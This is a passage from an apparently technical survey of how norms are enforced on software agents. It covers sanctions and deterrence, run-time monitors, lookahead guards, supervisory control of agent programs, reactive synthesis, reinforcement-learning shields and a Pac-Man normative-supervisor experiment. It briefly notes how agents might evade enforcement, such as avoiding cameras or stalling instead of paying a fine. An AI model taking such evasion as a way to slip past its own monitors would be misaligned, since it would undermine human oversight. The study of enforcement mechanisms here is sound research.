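| None | 0 | 1 | violate |
| Fine of 0.5, always imposed | 0 | 0.5 | violate |
| Fine of 2, always imposed | 0 | −1 | comply |
| Fine of 2, imposed on 40% of violations | 0 | 0.2 | violate |
| Regimentation | 0 | violation impossible | comply |

If the system detects a violation with probability p and imposes a fine F, the expected payoff from violating is 1 − pF, so the fine deters the agent only if F is greater than 1/p. With cameras on 40% of the corridors in Criado and Such's simulations, the fine would have to exceed 3.2 if the monitor used only the observed actions, and about 1.9 if it also inferred unseen actions by their approximate method. The fine would have to be higher for an agent that avoided the cameras.

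Grossi and colleagues warn that if a sanction is too severe, nothing is left to deter an agent from further violations after its first one. An agent that has already lost all its credits, for instance, loses nothing more by breaking the rule again. They also warn that punishing agents without reason makes the norms less able to motivate them.

A fine of 2 that is certain to follow deters an agent that would gain 1 from a violation, but not one that would gain 5. The higher gain may come from breaking the norm in an emergency, when the violation is desirable, or from a very profitable theft. The fine deters neither violation, because its effect depends only on the size of the gain. Setting the fine also requires a designer to know roughly what agents stand to gain, which is difficult in an open system.

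A designer can prevent some violations and punish others in the same system. Dastani and colleagues present a programming language in which "counts-as" rules define which situations are violations and "sanction rules" set the consequences. In their station program, a passenger on the platform without a ticket is fined 10 euros. Being on the train without a ticket has a special label, and the program blocks any action that would lead to a state with that label, so the passenger cannot board until they have bought a ticket. For this to work, the program must observe every action and determine its effect on the shared environment.

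### What a monitor can guarantee at run time

Many enforcers have no model of the agent and can observe only what it has done so far. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. According to Basin et al.'s (2012) summary of the result, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is one for which every violating sequence has a finite prefix that no continuation can make compliant. "The agent never writes to the file" is a safety property because once the agent has written to the file, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

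This is because the monitor must base its decision to halt on a finite history. If it halts a program after a history h because the full run would violate the policy, it would also halt any other run that begins with h. If one of those runs complied, the monitor would have stopped a program that broke no rule. A monitor can therefore stop all violations and nothing else only if every violating run has a prefix from which compliance is impossible. "The agent eventually makes a backup" cannot be enforced this way, because a backup could still follow any finite history.

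The monitor must also be able to check each run separately. Testerink gives the counterexample of a policy that requires at least one of the system's possible runs to start with a certain action. When a monitor observes a run that starts differently, it cannot determine whether another run would have started with that action. Permissions raise the same problem because they concern what an agent could have done.

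Schneider's result assumes that the monitor can prevent every action. Basin et al. refined this by distinguishing actions the monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A policy is then enforceable only if no action the monitor can only observe can turn a complying history into a violation. This is Ramadge and Wonham's controllability condition without a model that limits what the system can do. A monitor can enforce "no access after the deadline" by refusing access, but it cannot enforce "a report before the deadline" because it can neither produce the report nor stop the clock.

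### Looking a few steps ahead

A monitor may leave an agent stuck when it prevents a violation. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies enforcers that avoid this by looking ahead in a finite model of the system. The paper expresses norms in linear temporal logic, which describes properties of infinite runs using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next".

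Their enforcer is a guard, a function that takes the history so far and returns the set of states the system may enter next. It is similar to a supervisor but can disable any transition, so nothing in the model is uncontrollable. A guard is deadlock-free if it always leaves at least one next state available. Provided that the model has at least one complying run, a deadlock-free guard enforces a norm if it leaves some runs possible and all of them comply. The enforcement can meet two higher standards:

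- it is perfect if every complying run remains possible;
- it is optimal if no other deadlock-free guard that enforces the norm permits all the same runs and more.

One of their examples has two branches. The first passes through two harmless states and then enters a violation state, while the second stays in harmless states forever. A guard that checks three steps ahead detects the violation from the start and closes the first branch. A guard that checks only two steps ahead lets the system enter that branch, detects the violation one step later, and has to disable the only way forward, so the system deadlocks.

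Alechina and colleagues prove that a guard can perfectly enforce any safety norm if it looks far enough ahead. For a norm of the form "always p", a lookahead equal to the number of states in the model is enough. Some norms need a lookahead as long as the longest path without a cycle. However, one step is enough for "always p" if the system can always stay in its current state and every starting point has at least one complying run.

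Looking one step ahead is also enough if the designer identifies the unsafe states beforehand. For norms whose violations depend only on the current state and a fixed number of steps after it, Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm that lists every state from which all paths lead to a violation. Its running time is on the order of the number of states times the number of transitions. At run time, the guard only has to check whether the next state is on the list. This is close to how supervisor synthesis deletes unsafe states when every event in the plant is controllable.

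Norms that require something to happen eventually are harder to enforce. Suppose a system starts in state s₀, can stay there indefinitely, and can move permanently to state s₁. The norm requires it to reach s₁ eventually. A guard that always allows both options does not enforce the norm, because the system might never leave s₀. A guard that forces the move by some deadline does enforce it, but excludes complying runs that leave later. However late the deadline, a guard that allowed one more step would still enforce the norm and exclude fewer complying runs, so no guard is perfect or optimal here. Alechina and colleagues show that, with enough lookahead, a guard can still enforce such norms whenever compliance is possible, though it excludes some complying runs.

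For norms in general, deciding whether a given deadlock-free guard enforces a norm is PSPACE-hard, and Alechina and colleagues' method can take doubly exponential time. Their guards also need a complete and accurate record of the past.

### Controllers that halt and controllers that repair

Testerink's controllers read the actions that an agent attempts, one at a time, and produce the sequence that the system executes. A controller can allow an action, suppress it or insert others, but it cannot retract actions that the system has already executed. It has no model of the agent and no lookahead.

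Testerink defines a norm as a pair (V, σ), where V is the set of finite histories whose last action is a violation, and σ is the sanction, also an action. A regimenting controller executes the longest initial part of the agent's sequence that contains no violation, and then stops. A sanctioning controller executes the whole sequence and inserts σ immediately after each violation.

In the example, an unknown agent uses a file system, and the norm requires it to save between any two writes. The sanction, "undo", reverses the last action. The table shows how the two controllers treat the same session.

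| | Sequence of actions |
|---|---|
| Agent attempts | write, save, write, read, write, save |
| Regimenting controller executes | write, save, write, read |
| Sanctioning controller executes | write, save, write, read, write, undo, save |

The regimenting controller ends the session at the third write. A supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's sense would block that write but let the agent save and then write again, so it could enforce the same norm with less disruption.

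Testerink uses two standards from the literature on security monitors to state what the controllers achieve. Both require a controller's output always to have the property being enforced. Precise enforcement also requires the controller to pass on every correct sequence unchanged, action by action. For effective enforcement, the output for a correct sequence need only be equivalent to that sequence. Two sequences are equivalent here if they differ only in how often the same sanction is repeated in a row.

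The sequences that never violate a norm form a safety property, and Testerink proves that a controller is regimenting if and only if it enforces that property precisely. Sanctioning requires a larger set, the compliant sequences, in which the sanction immediately follows every violation. This set is not always a safety property. For example, "write, write" is not compliant but becomes compliant if "undo" follows. A controller that can only halt the agent cannot allow the second write and still guarantee compliance, because the agent might not undo it.

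A sanctioning controller solves this by inserting the sanction itself, whereas a classical supervisor cannot insert actions. Testerink proves that a sanctioning controller effectively enforces the compliant set. Other controllers can also do this by halting before a violation.

The controller guarantees that a sanction follows every violation, but the value of that guarantee depends on what the sanction does. "Undo" removes the forbidden write regardless of what the agent wants. A controller that imposed a fine instead would satisfy the same definition, but the write would stand, and the agent would have a reason to avoid the next one only if the fine exceeded what the write was worth to it.

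## Supervisory control applied to agent programs and norms (2012–2018)

Testerink's controllers have no model of the agent and observe only the actions it attempts. But designers can often read an agent's program and use it as the model. *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) extended Ramadge and Wonham's theory to agent programs, treating the program as the plant. Later work applied the theory to norms, including norms that agents can break.

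### Programs that define languages

ConGolog is a programming language for agents. Its basic steps are actions, which correspond to events in supervisory control. A program can arrange actions in sequences, conditionals and loops, or run several parts concurrently. It can also leave choices open: "a | b" lets the agent do either a or b, "a*" lets it do a any number of times, and "πx" lets it pick any suitable object x. A program with many open choices can serve as the plant because it covers everything the agent might do.

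A separate theory specifies when each action is possible and which facts it changes. De Giacomo and colleagues write this theory in the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about change in which a situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the situation before any action has happened, and do(a, s) is the situation after the agent does a in situation s. Facts that can change between situations, such as whether an object is broken, are called fluents.

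A supervisor observes only actions, so the actions so far must determine which part of the program remains. Compare the programs (a; b) | (a; c) and a; (b | c), where the semicolon means "then" and the bar means "or". Both can produce a followed by b, or a followed by c. Under (a; b) | (a; c), the agent commits to b or c when it does a, and the supervisor cannot tell which. Under a; (b | c), the agent can still do either after a.

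A program is situation-determined if the actions performed so far always determine the remaining program, as they do for a; (b | c). A programmer can make any ConGolog program meet this requirement by recording each hidden choice as an extra action, but the supervisor then has to observe the extra actions too.

Each situation-determined program defines three languages, which correspond to those of an automaton G.

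| Language of the program | Counterpart for an automaton |
|---|---|
| Runs: all action sequences the program can produce | closed behaviour, L(G) |
| Complete runs: those after which the program may terminate | marked behaviour, Lₘ(G) |
| Good runs: those that can continue to a complete run | prefix closure of Lₘ(G) |

A program is nonblocking if every run can be continued until the program finishes. To restrict an agent, the designer writes a second program, the specification, and runs the two in lockstep so that an action occurs only if both programs allow it. This is the synchronous product in another form. A search operator can then remove every run that cannot finish.

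### Keeping a child out of the mud

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate supervision with a child and a babysitter. The child's program describes what the child might do, and the babysitter's program describes what is allowed. The babysitter can keep the child indoors, but once the child is in the garden after rain, nobody can prevent it from getting muddy. If getting muddy is forbidden, the babysitter has to keep the child indoors after rain, even though going outside breaks no rule.

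Their formal example is an agent with an infinite supply of objects. It picks one, uses it as often as it likes and then discards it. An object may break during use, and the agent must then repair it. The specification allows each object to break at most once before the agent discards it.

If the supervisor can block breaking, the agent can keep using a repaired object, and the supervisor only has to prevent a second break. If the supervisor cannot block breaking, any further use might break the object again, so the supervisor has to block "use" after a repair. The agent can then only discard the object.

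De Giacomo and colleagues also consider relaxing the specification so that it no longer constrains uncontrollable actions. The relaxed specification is always controllable, but it may permit behaviour the designer wanted to rule out. In this example it has no effect, and objects can break as often as before.

Whether an action is controllable may depend on the situation. For example, a payment system might be able to refuse a card while connected to the bank but not during an outage. Ramadge and Wonham fix the set of controllable events for the whole model, though a modeller could get the same effect by giving the payment a different label in each situation.

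The main theorem is that every pair of agent program and specification has exactly one maximally permissive supervisor. The proof takes the union of all controllable sets of complete runs that satisfy the specification, as Ramadge and Wonham did, and does not require finitely many states. The union may be empty. For example, suppose an agent must start with a controllable action, and can then do either something harmless or something that the specification forbids and the supervisor cannot block. The supervisor then has to stop the agent from starting.

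### Deciding one action at a time

The union is a set of action sequences, and ConGolog may have no finite program for it. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore describe the supervisor as mostly of theoretical interest, and propose to make its decisions while the agent runs. Under their rule for supervised execution, the agent may do an action a if:

- the agent's program and the specification both allow a;
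- when a is controllable, every sequence of uncontrollable actions that could follow it on a complete run of the agent also lies on a complete run of the specification.

In the child's case, the rule blocks going outside because getting muddy could follow and the specification excludes it.

In a second theorem, De Giacomo and colleagues state that supervised execution produces exactly the complete runs that the maximally permissive supervisor allows. The rule as written seems too weak for this. One example is a version of the purchasing agent that can pay a fine after overspending and become idle again. Its norm is never to overspend, and the specification allows everything except payment after a price rise.

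After "order", the only uncontrollable actions are a delivery and a price rise. The specification allows both, since it forbids only payment after a price rise, so the rule permits the order. If the price then rises, the supervisor has to block payment and the agent is stuck. The maximally permissive supervisor, as De Giacomo and colleagues define it, would have blocked the order.

The rule covers uncontrollable actions that violate the specification, but not dead ends that the supervisor creates by blocking something later. The classical algorithm finds these because it alternates between the two kinds of deletion until nothing changes. De Giacomo and colleagues recognise that supervised execution can reach dead ends, and add a search for a way to finish. This search doesn't help here, because the agent can finish if the goods arrive.

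Their definition of controllability also differs from the classical one in a way that affects safety. Under it, an uncontrollable action counts only if the agent's program could still terminate afterwards. In the original purchasing example, a price rise leads only to a dead end, so it doesn't count. The resulting supervisor therefore permits orders, whereas Ramadge and Wonham's forbids them. The definition is reasonable if the agent and its environment avoid dead ends on their own, but a seller has no reason to avoid them.

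### Agents that learn as they act

The 2012 framework also assumes that the agent learns nothing while it runs. A travel agent program, for instance, must query the airline to find out whether a flight has free seats. In 2016, *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus*, by Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, extended the framework to agents that acquire such knowledge as they run.

They model sensing as two actions. The agent asks a question, and a report with the answer then arrives from outside. Since the report is an action, it becomes part of the history, and the agent can reason from everything the history implies.

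One of their examples translates into a choice between two sellers. One seller is reliable, and the other may add an unauthorised charge that the supervisor cannot block, but the agent does not know which is which. The 2012 definition gives two supervisors, one for each possibility, and each permits an order from the seller that is reliable in its case. Using the right supervisor requires knowing which seller is reliable. The 2016 definition gives a single supervisor that must be correct in both cases, so it does not permit an order from either seller.

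If the agent first asks which seller is reliable, one supervisor can handle both answers. It permits the question and, after the answer arrives, permits only the safe order. Asking can therefore let the supervisor permit more, even though it doesn't reduce the danger itself.

Banihashemi and colleagues prove that this supervisor always exists, is unique and is nonblocking. A supervisor with a partial view may have no best solution, but in their setting the supervisor observes every action and lacks only knowledge of some facts about the world. They also require that the actions so far always determine the agent's remaining program. The supervisor can therefore distinguish any two different histories, and the union of two correct solutions is still correct.

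The supervisor may also be unsure which actions it can block. It then treats an action as uncontrollable unless it knows the action is controllable. This is safe, but it can lead the supervisor to block earlier actions unnecessarily.

The guarantees again cover only outside actions from which the agent can still finish. Banihashemi and colleagues say they mean sensor reports and external requests, and they leave adversarial actions to future work. Their results therefore do not show that an agent stays within a norm when another agent is trying to trap it.

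### What an infinite state space costs

ConGolog programs can refer to infinitely many objects, and a fluent can hold any number, so programmers can easily write some norms that no finite automaton can express. One such norm is that an agent must never spend more credits than it has earned. A programmer can store the balance, which needs no cap, in a fluent and allow "spend" only when the balance is positive.

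No algorithm can make the supervisor's decisions in every case. The supervisor has to determine whether the agent's program can still terminate after a given action. A program with two unbounded counters can simulate any computer, so a general method for determining this would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. The theorems prove that the best supervisor exists, but they do not give a procedure that always finds it.

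If the set of objects is finite, a ConGolog program has only finitely many configurations. As future work, De Giacomo and colleagues suggest translating such programs into finite-state machines, computing the supervisor with the classical algorithm, and translating it back into a program. The agent would then not need to search while it runs.

Banihashemi and colleagues suggest bounded action theories as a possible compromise. These theories allow infinitely many objects, but fluents can hold for only a limited number of them at any moment. For example, a purchasing agent might handle an unlimited number of orders over time but never have more than fifty open at once. Algorithms can check temporal properties of such agents, and Banihashemi and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that algorithms could also synthesise supervisors for them.

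Planning supervision at a higher level also reduces the work. In *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (2018), the same three researchers let one high-level action stand for a whole low-level program. They give conditions under which a high-level action is controllable only if the supervisor can control the program behind it. The designer can then compute a supervisor for the small high-level model and work out the details of each permitted action separately. For the purchasing agent, a single action "buy" could stand for ordering, waiting and paying. The supervisor can prevent the agent from starting to buy, but it cannot choose between a delivery and a price rise, so the high-level model must still include these as uncontrollable outcomes.

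### Norm enforcement as a synthesis problem

A ConGolog specification describes what the agent may do, but normative systems also need to represent what happens after a violation. In *Norm Enforcement as Supervisory Control*, Dastani, Sardina and Yazdanpanah (2017) use techniques from supervisory control to model three well-known types of enforcement mechanism. This gives normative multi-agent systems a meaning in terms of formal languages. It also allows a computer to synthesise the enforcement mechanism for a restricted class of systems and properties that Dastani and colleagues consider fairly expressive.

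The purchasing agent illustrates how a designer might encode a prohibition and a sanction, though the encoding below does not come from the 2017 paper. The agent's states are 0 (idle), 1 (quote in hand), 2 (order placed), 3 (goods delivered), 4 (price raised) and 5 (over budget).

To encode a prohibition on overspending, the designer forbids state 5, and the supervisor blocks every order, as before.

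To encode a sanction, the designer leaves state 5 in the model and adds two events that can follow it:

- "fine" leads from state 5 to state 0, and represents the agent paying a penalty;
- "quote" leads from state 5 to state 1, and represents the agent going back to business without paying.

The norm now forbids a new quote in state 5 until the agent has paid. The supervisor can block "quote", and the agent can still return to state 0 through "fine", so the algorithm deletes no states. The supervisor blocks only that quote, and permits orders and even the payment that takes the agent over its budget.

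This works only if the supervisor can enforce the sanction by withholding something from the agent. If sellers publish their prices, the supervisor may be unable to prevent the agent from getting quotes. State 5 is then unsafe, because the agent can go on to get the forbidden quote. The algorithm deletes state 5, then state 4 and then state 2, and the supervisor again has to block every order to prevent the violation, since it cannot enforce the sanction afterwards.

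| Norm | Can the supervisor block "quote"? | What it blocks | Can the agent buy goods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overspend | yes | "order" in state 1 | no |
| After overspending, no new quote until the fine is paid | yes | "quote" in state 5 | yes |
| The same sanction | no | "order" in state 1 | no |

Even when the sanction works as intended, the supervisor cannot make the agent pay, because nonblocking guarantees only that payment remains possible. The agent can stay in state 5 indefinitely, and no history in the model then violates the norm. The agent has a reason to pay if it wants to continue trading, but not if it has already bought everything it needs. How well the sanction works therefore depends on how much the agent values future trade, which the model does not represent.

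The designer could change the meaning of "fine" so that the company's bank deducts the money automatically. If the supervisor cannot block the deduction, "fine" becomes an uncontrollable event. The agent can no longer refuse to pay, but the model still does not guarantee that the deduction ever happens, because an uncontrollable event may occur at any time but does not have to.

### Obligations, deadlines and forcing

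Suppose the company also requires the agent to pay the fine within three days. In a model without clock times, the designer can add an uncontrollable event "deadline" that leads from state 5 to a new state, "overdue", and forbid that state. State 5 is then unsafe, because the deadline can pass before the agent pays, and the supervisor can neither prevent the deadline nor pay on the agent's behalf. The deletions spread back as before until the supervisor blocks every order, which meets the obligation to pay on time by ensuring that the agent never owes a fine.

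The library can prevent late returns only by lending nothing. Similarly, any supervisor that can only block events must either prevent the situation in which the obligation applies or rely on the plant to act in time.

Brandin and Wonham added time to the theory in a 1994 paper. Their timed models contain an event called "tick", which marks one unit of time on a global clock. The designer can set a minimum number of ticks before an event may occur and, optionally, a maximum number before it must occur. The designer also declares some events forcible, so the supervisor can make them happen before the next tick.

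A supervisor in this setting still cannot stop time, but it can force certain events to occur before the next tick, and the definition of controllability changes to reflect this. Ordinarily "tick" is uncontrollable, so a history is unsafe if a tick would lead out of the permitted language. But if a permitted forcible event is available at that point, the supervisor can force it first, and the history is safe. Controllable languages are still closed under union, so there is still a largest one.

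With one tick per day, the designer can split state 5 into three states, for zero, one and two days since the overspending. A third tick leads to "overdue". If "fine" is forcible, the supervisor can let two ticks pass while the agent decides when to pay, and then force the fine before the third, so it no longer has to block orders. If "fine" is not forcible, all three states are unsafe and the supervisor must block orders again.

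| What the supervisor can do about the fine | How it meets the three-day deadline |
|---|---|
| Only block events | it blocks every order, so no fine is ever due |
| Force the fine before a tick | it permits orders and forces payment on the last day |

Counting days makes the model larger. A three-day deadline turns one state into three, and a thirty-day deadline turns it into thirty. When several deadlines run at the same time, these numbers multiply, just as the numbers of states multiply when several agents are modelled together.

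The plant determines which events are forcible, just as it determines which are controllable. A company can force a fine if it can debit the agent's account, and an operating system can force a program to close. But nobody can force an agent to write an honest report by the end of the day. If a designer declares that event forcible anyway, the supervisor's guarantee will be false. Forcing also leaves the agent less freedom than blocking does, because the agent does not choose the action.

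Some models appear to enforce obligations by blocking alone. Alechina and colleagues let a guard enforce the requirement that a system eventually reach a certain state by blocking the alternatives. This works because their runs are infinite, so the system must always move to another state, even if only one move remains. In Ramadge and Wonham's basic theory, a plant may simply stop, so an agent whose only permitted event is "fine" can still avoid paying by doing nothing. A designer who uses a guard to enforce an obligation should therefore check that the real agent cannot stop.

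### When agents comply but the norm fails

A supervisor can enforce a norm perfectly without achieving the norm's purpose. The company forbids overspending because it wants to buy goods at an acceptable price. Under the prohibition, the purchasing agent never overspends, but it also never buys anything. A monitor that counted only violations would not detect this failure.

Since the supervisor is already maximally permissive, someone has to change the norm or the plant. In a changing environment, a norm that once worked may also stop achieving its purpose.

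*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a framework that addresses this problem while the system is running. It models the multi-agent system as a set of states with transitions between them. Each norm comes into force under a stated condition and has a deadline and a sanction. One component monitors the agents and sanctions violations. The framework also evaluates how the system behaves under the norms in force and selects which to revise.

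To make such a decision, a designer needs to know whether agents comply and whether the system achieves its purpose. If the system falls short because agents often violate a norm, a higher sanction may help. If it falls short even though agents comply, a higher sanction would only enforce the wrong rule more strictly. If the system does well despite frequent violations, the norm may be unnecessary.

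The framework assumes a perfect monitor for each norm. With an imperfect monitor, like those in Criado and Such's simulations, a designer could easily mistake undetected violations for compliance and conclude that agents were following a useless norm when they were ignoring a useful one.

The way a norm is enforced also affects what a designer can learn about it. If agents can violate a norm and pay a fine, the designer can compare what happens when they comply with what happens when they don't. This comparison can mislead, because agents may break norms mainly in unusual circumstances. Regimentation prevents violations, so it removes even this imperfect evidence. Under the prohibition, the purchasing agent never places an order, so its record doesn't show how often prices rise or what the company loses by not buying.

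When a regimented norm changes at run time, the agent may already be in a state that the new norm makes unsafe. Suppose the company replaces the sanction with the prohibition while the agent is waiting for an order in state 2. The new supervisor would not have let the agent reach that state. If the price now rises, it can only block payment, which leaves the agent stuck. The change is safe while the agent is idle, has only a quote or has already received the goods at the original price, so the company should keep the old supervisor running until the agent reaches one of those states.

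## Reactive synthesis and shields for learning agents (2015–2026)

Computer scientists compute controllers from rules using reactive synthesis, which Alonzo Church proposed in 1957. It derives a program whose outputs satisfy a logical formula whatever inputs the program receives. The field developed largely separately from supervisory control, but Ehlers and colleagues showed exactly where the two overlap. Researchers later used reactive synthesis to build shields, which keep learning agents from taking unsafe actions.

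### A program that is correct for every input

A reactive program runs forever, and at every step it reads inputs and sets outputs. The designer writes the requirements as a formula in a temporal logic, with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually". Until the late 1980s, researchers extracted a program from a proof that the formula was satisfiable, meaning that some sequence of inputs and outputs makes it true. Such a program may fail on other inputs. Several researchers then treated synthesis as a game between the program and its environment. They called a formula realisable if the program has a strategy that satisfies it for every sequence of inputs.

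A formula can be unrealisable for reasons that are easy to miss. In the reactive version of Ehlers and colleagues' coffee machine, the input is whether the user has pressed the button, and the outputs are grinding and brewing. When the user presses the button, the machine must grind in that step and the next, then brew for three steps without grinding. If the user presses the button in steps 1 and 2, the machine must not grind in step 3 because of the first press, but must grind then because of the second, so no program can satisfy the formula.

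Ehlers and colleagues describe two repairs. The designer can require only that the machine eventually starts a cup after each press, although this sets no limit on the delay and lets one cup count for several presses. Alternatively, the designer can assume that nobody presses the button while the machine is running. The formula then becomes "if the assumption holds, so does the requirement", which does not constrain the program if a user presses the button anyway.

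In supervisory control, an assumption of this kind belongs in the plant. Classical reactive synthesis has no separate plant, and any input can arrive at any step unless the formula rules it out. A designer can write the plant into the formula, but for most temporal logics, synthesis time grows at least exponentially with the formula's length. Some robot motion planning methods avoid this growth by using a restricted part of linear temporal logic, and they run in time polynomial in the number of regions in the robot's workspace.

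### "Can still finish" and "will finish"

The nonblocking condition requires only that a system can always finish its task, whereas reactive synthesis usually deals with liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens.

Linear temporal logic cannot express the nonblocking condition, because it describes each run of a system separately. Suppose that one machine can either wait or finish at every step, and another can only wait. Every run of the second machine is also a run of the first, so a formula that holds on all runs of the first holds on all runs of the second. But only the first machine is nonblocking. Ehlers and colleagues therefore use a logic that can also refer to the different ways a run could continue. In that logic, the nonblocking condition is

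AG EF acc,

which means that from every reachable state (AG), some path leads to a marked state (EF acc).

AG EF acc also has a maximally permissive solution whenever it has any solution, but a liveness condition may have solutions without a maximally permissive one. Alechina and colleagues' guards, for example, could always allow one more step of delay. Reactive synthesis therefore usually looks for any program that satisfies the formula.

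### Turning a supervisor into a strategy

Ehlers and colleagues prove that the basic supervisory control problem can be translated into a reactive synthesis problem that has a plant and asks for the most permissive strategy. Their translation has three steps:

1. Form the product of the plant and an automaton for the norm, and mark only the states that both automata mark. The norm is now part of the plant, and the only remaining requirement is that the system be nonblocking.
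2. Turn this product into a game. At each state x, the supervisor has one option for every controllable event that is possible there, and an extra option, ⊥, that enables none of them. It may leave several options open. After option c, either c or any uncontrollable event possible at x can occur. After ⊥, only uncontrollable events can occur, and if there are none the game returns to x.
3. Require the strategy to satisfy AG EF acc.

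In the original purchasing example, the agent can cancel or order in state 1, so the supervisor has the options "cancel", "order" and ⊥. In state 2 the supervisor has only ⊥, after which the goods may arrive or the price may rise. The plant's six states become 17 positions in the game. The most permissive strategy removes "order" in state 1, just as the supervisor did.

For a plant with n states and m controllable events, the game has at most n(m + 2) positions, so the translation takes polynomial time. The maximally permissive strategy in the game gives the maximally permissive supervisor for the plant, and vice versa. For arbitrary formulas, Ehlers and colleagues leave open how to tell whether a most permissive strategy exists and how to compute it.

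They also noted that most case studies had used only one of the two frameworks, which made the frameworks hard to compare in practice. *Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control* (2019) therefore modelled two examples in both, using the synthesis tools TuLiP and Supremica.

### How a shield finds the safe actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions work best in each state. It has to try actions to find out what they lead to, so it may break a rule many times while learning. A designer can penalise violations, but *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) points out that penalties often give only limited guarantees. Building norms into the rewards also means retraining the agent whenever a norm changes.

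A shield restricts the agent's actions from outside. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, using a safety property in linear temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm computes the shield before the agent starts learning, by solving a safety game. In each round, the agent chooses an action, and the environment then chooses one of that action's possible outcomes. The algorithm finds the largest set W of safe states such that, in every state of W, the agent has at least one action whose outcomes all lie in W. An action is safe if all its outcomes lie in W.

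Suppose a robot leaves its charging dock along a corridor. Each move uses one unit of charge on a dry floor and two on a wet one, and the robot cannot tell in advance whether the floor will be wet. It must never run out of charge away from the dock. The algorithm first deletes the states in which the robot is away from the dock with no charge. It then deletes the state at distance 1 with one unit of charge, because the move back may need two. Next it deletes the state at distance 2 with three units, because a move back may lead to the state just deleted.

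When the deletions stop, W contains the states in which the robot has at least 2d units of charge at distance d. Moving one step further away is safe only if the robot has at least 2d + 4 units, since it may use two on that step and then need 2(d + 1) to return. Starting with ten units, the robot can go two steps out on a wet floor and three on a dry one.

Shield synthesis is the deletion procedure of supervisor synthesis, with the agent's actions as controllable events and their outcomes as uncontrollable ones. The shield does not need marked states, but it must always leave the agent at least one action. A most permissive shield exists for safety properties for the same reason that a most permissive supervisor does. However, a robot can satisfy a safety property by never leaving its dock, so the reward has to give it a reason to leave.

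A shield that guards against the worst case can be very strict, so some shields permit an action if the probability that it leads to an unsafe state is below a threshold. Such a shield could let a purchasing agent place an order despite a one-in-a-thousand chance that the price rises afterwards. But the risk accumulates, and over a thousand such orders the chance of at least one price rise is about 63%.

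### Masking actions or correcting them

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it masks the unsafe actions and the agent chooses among the rest, just as a supervisor disables events in a plant. If it acts after, it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. This works even with an agent whose program cannot be changed, because the shield only needs to intercept the agent's output. It also gives the shield more power than a classical supervisor, which can disable events but cannot cause them, as the shield does when it replaces an action.

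The choice between masking and correcting actions affects what the agent learns. Under masking, the agent never tries an unsafe action and so never learns its value. When a shield corrects actions, the designer must decide which action to credit with the outcome. Suppose the robot chooses to move out with too little charge and the shield sends it back. If the learning algorithm credits the result to "move out", the robot learns that this choice is as good as "move back" and keeps making it. Crediting the result to "move back", or penalising the unsafe choice, avoids this. With either masking or correction, the safety guarantee depends on keeping the shield in place after training.

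### Learning under a classical supervisor

A supervisor from Ramadge and Wonham's theory can also serve as the mask. It lists the events permitted after each history, and the agent learns which of them to choose. Learning can then account for costs and probabilities, which a logical model leaves out.

Take the purchasing agent with refunds, and suppose that it earns 10 on goods delivered at the original price and loses 5 whenever it has to request a refund. If the price rises with probability p, an order is worth

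10(1 − p) − 5p = 10 − 15p

on average. Ordering is therefore profitable only if p is below two thirds. The supervisor permits orders whatever p is, and blocks only payment after a price rise. The agent learns from experience whether orders are worthwhile, and it never has to overspend to discover that overspending is forbidden.

A maximally permissive supervisor blocks only what every correct supervisor must block, so the best policy the agent can learn under it is also the best available under any correct supervisor. A stricter supervisor, such as one that achieves only a normal sublanguage, might exclude that policy.

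The nonblocking condition also gives a stronger guarantee while an agent explores. If a finite system is nonblocking and every permitted event has at least some fixed positive probability of occurring, the system reaches a marked state with probability 1. In Ramadge and Wonham's maze, a cat that keeps trying every open door at random will eventually come home. Once it stops exploring and follows a fixed policy, it may again walk back and forth between rooms 1 and 3 forever, so the designer has to reward it for coming home.

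### Consulting a theorem prover at every step

For shields and classical supervisors, somebody must turn the norms into a single formula or automaton before synthesis. This is difficult when norms have exceptions, conflict or change while the agent is running. Neufeld and colleagues developed a "normative supervisor" that works out what the norms require at each step. It masks actions but does not compute its decisions in advance from a model of the plant.

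The normative supervisor receives the current state and the list of actions available to the agent. It translates them, together with the norms, into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which further information can overturn a conclusion. The theorem prover SPINdle then derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest learned value.

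The logic has rules that hold without exception, rules that normally hold, and "defeaters", which can prevent a conclusion without establishing the opposite. A defeater can express a permission as an exception to a ban. When two rules conflict, a priority order can determine which one applies. Other rules state that one thing counts as another, so that a ban on an abstract action can rule out a concrete one.

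Neufeld and colleagues tested the normative supervisor on the game Pac-Man. The player moves Pac-Man through a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, and wins by eating all the pellets. The ghosts can eat Pac-Man, but after he eats a "power pellet" they become scared, and he can then eat them for 200 points each. The norm forbids eating ghosts. If a scared ghost could move into the cell north of Pac-Man, moving north counts as eating it, so the prover derives that Pac-Man must not move north.

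The agent trained on 250 games without the norm and learned to eat ghosts. It then played 1,000 games under each set of norms.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and no power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and stay out of the regions around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

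The ban on eating ghosts removed almost all violations and barely affected the share of games won. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to derive its conclusions, which was fast enough for the game. In the last row, the agent could not win because some of the food lay in the forbidden regions.

### When every action breaks a norm

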